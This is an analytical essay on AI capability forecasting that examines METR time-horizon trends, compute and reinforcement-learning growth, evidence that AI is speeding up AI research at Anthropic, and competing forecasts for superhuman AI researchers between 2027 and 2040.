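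Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this objection using figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, OpenAI's models have a time horizon of about 12 minutes in the company's own work, and the horizon at Google is about 9 minutes. Extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that the gap is growing.

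The choice of 80 percent accounts for some of the gap. If a tenth of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible or too vague for anyone, a model has to complete 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. According to the OpenAI report that Naam draws on, agents in October 2026 completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly two and a half hours, which is a tenth of METR's figure rather than a thirtieth.

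The same report weakens the claim that performance on real work is falling further behind the benchmark. The 46 percent was up from 23 percent in March. On a success curve as steep as METR's, that is one and a half doublings in seven months, or one every 4.6 months, and a shallower curve would imply more doublings. This estimate is rough because staff may have handed over different tasks in October, but it suggests that practical ability is well behind the benchmark and growing at a broadly similar rate. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a constant tenfold lag means that practical ability reaches each level about a year after the benchmark does.

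### Causes that could run out

Moore extended his trend line in 1975 by asking how long each of its causes would last. The main causes of AI capability gains are more training compute, better algorithms and reinforcement learning.

Effective compute has grown about 30-fold a year. If spending and the length of training runs stopped growing, better chips and a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms would still raise effective compute about ninefold a year. If the time horizon grows as a fixed power of effective compute, its doubling time would then lengthen from 3.6 months to 5.6. It would lengthen further if algorithms improved more slowly without new compute, as they probably would.

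Reinforcement learning can give a temporary boost. Suppose a company raises reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 1 percent to 50 percent in two years, while total compute grows fivefold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 1,250-fold over those two years. After that, its share can at most double, so it has to grow at about the same rate as the total. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* therefore predicted that the trend would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

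The time-horizon trend is also worryingly young. Its record goes back only to 2019, while Moore's law lasted for decades. By the rule that uses only a trend's age, exponential growth in the horizon has an even chance of lasting more than another seven years, but the current fast rate is more likely than not to end within three.

Doublings may be a better measure of a trend's length than years. METR's time horizon doubled about 11 times between 2019 and early 2025 and almost five times since, for a total of about 16. Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled 14 times between 1971 and 2000. If a trend ends because each doubling uses up some of a limited resource, such as money, electricity or training data, the AI trend has already gone through about as many doublings as the chip trend had by 2000. If it ends because of a recession or a new law, calendar time is the relevant measure,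 and the AI trend is still short. Faster growth also reaches any limit sooner. At METR's current rate, a limit ten times higher would delay the slowdown by only one year.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The usual reply is that AI's youth matters less because AI has begun to improve itself. Keeping Moore's law at a constant rate took an 18-fold increase in research effort. If AI models can do research, the effective number of researchers can grow as fast as companies can add computers, and progress could accelerate.

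The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data and staff. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since. That is 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026. The speed-up due to AI alone is then

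1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7.

Each number in that calculation is uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimated overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, which would put AI's part between 1.1 and 2.5. The 80 percent figure is an acknowledged guess. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. An index of test scores, like the time horizon, has the problem that its steps are unequal.

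Small experiments point the same way. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a training script run faster with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast on this single task.

Faster work on such tasks doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because part of the time goes into waiting for experiments. By Amdahl's law, if waiting takes a quarter of the time and everything else goes 1.8 times as fast, research as a whole goes 1.5 times as fast. However fast everything else becomes, research can never go more than four times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns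 at Anthropic so far. That is useful evidence about the present, but such a bottleneck has little effect until the other work has become very fast.

Chips are a cautionary precedent because engineers have long used computers to design better ones, and transistor counts did not accelerate as a result. AI could differ because it can take over much more of the work, including choosing what to try next, though it has not taken over all of it. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, but was uncertain, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

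### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts in both directions as such evidence came in. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because METR had changed its tasks. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) turned to other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers. Nobody knew how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, and people still disagreed about the shape of the curve.

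METR's report on Anthropic then led forecasters to move their dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

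Their methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Extending the recent pace without further acceleration gives the end of 2027, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on a feedback loop. The earliest date comes from taking the group's older simulation and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Even in the most aggressive version of that simulation, such a speed-up had less than a 4 percent chance. Keeping only those runs is sensible if the simulation was sound and events were surprising, but if it was wrong about how AI progress works, the same runs may be wrong about 2027 too.

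In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, the AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. His median date for full automation was 2040. The AI Futures Project gives a similar level of ability a higher probability, even by a date one year earlier. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2040 exists because automating AI research is a much narrower goal than automating all work, but Erdil and the project also disagree about the next two years.

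Erdil's estimate could hold even if the time horizon keeps doubling. Models could go on to complete month-long programming tasks while judgment, slow experiments and work that no program can score hold back progress on everything else. The number of people who have moved their forecasts to earlier dates isn't strong evidence against the estimate either. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many forecasters revising their views in response to the same METR report, so their agreement mostly reflects one partly redacted study of one company.
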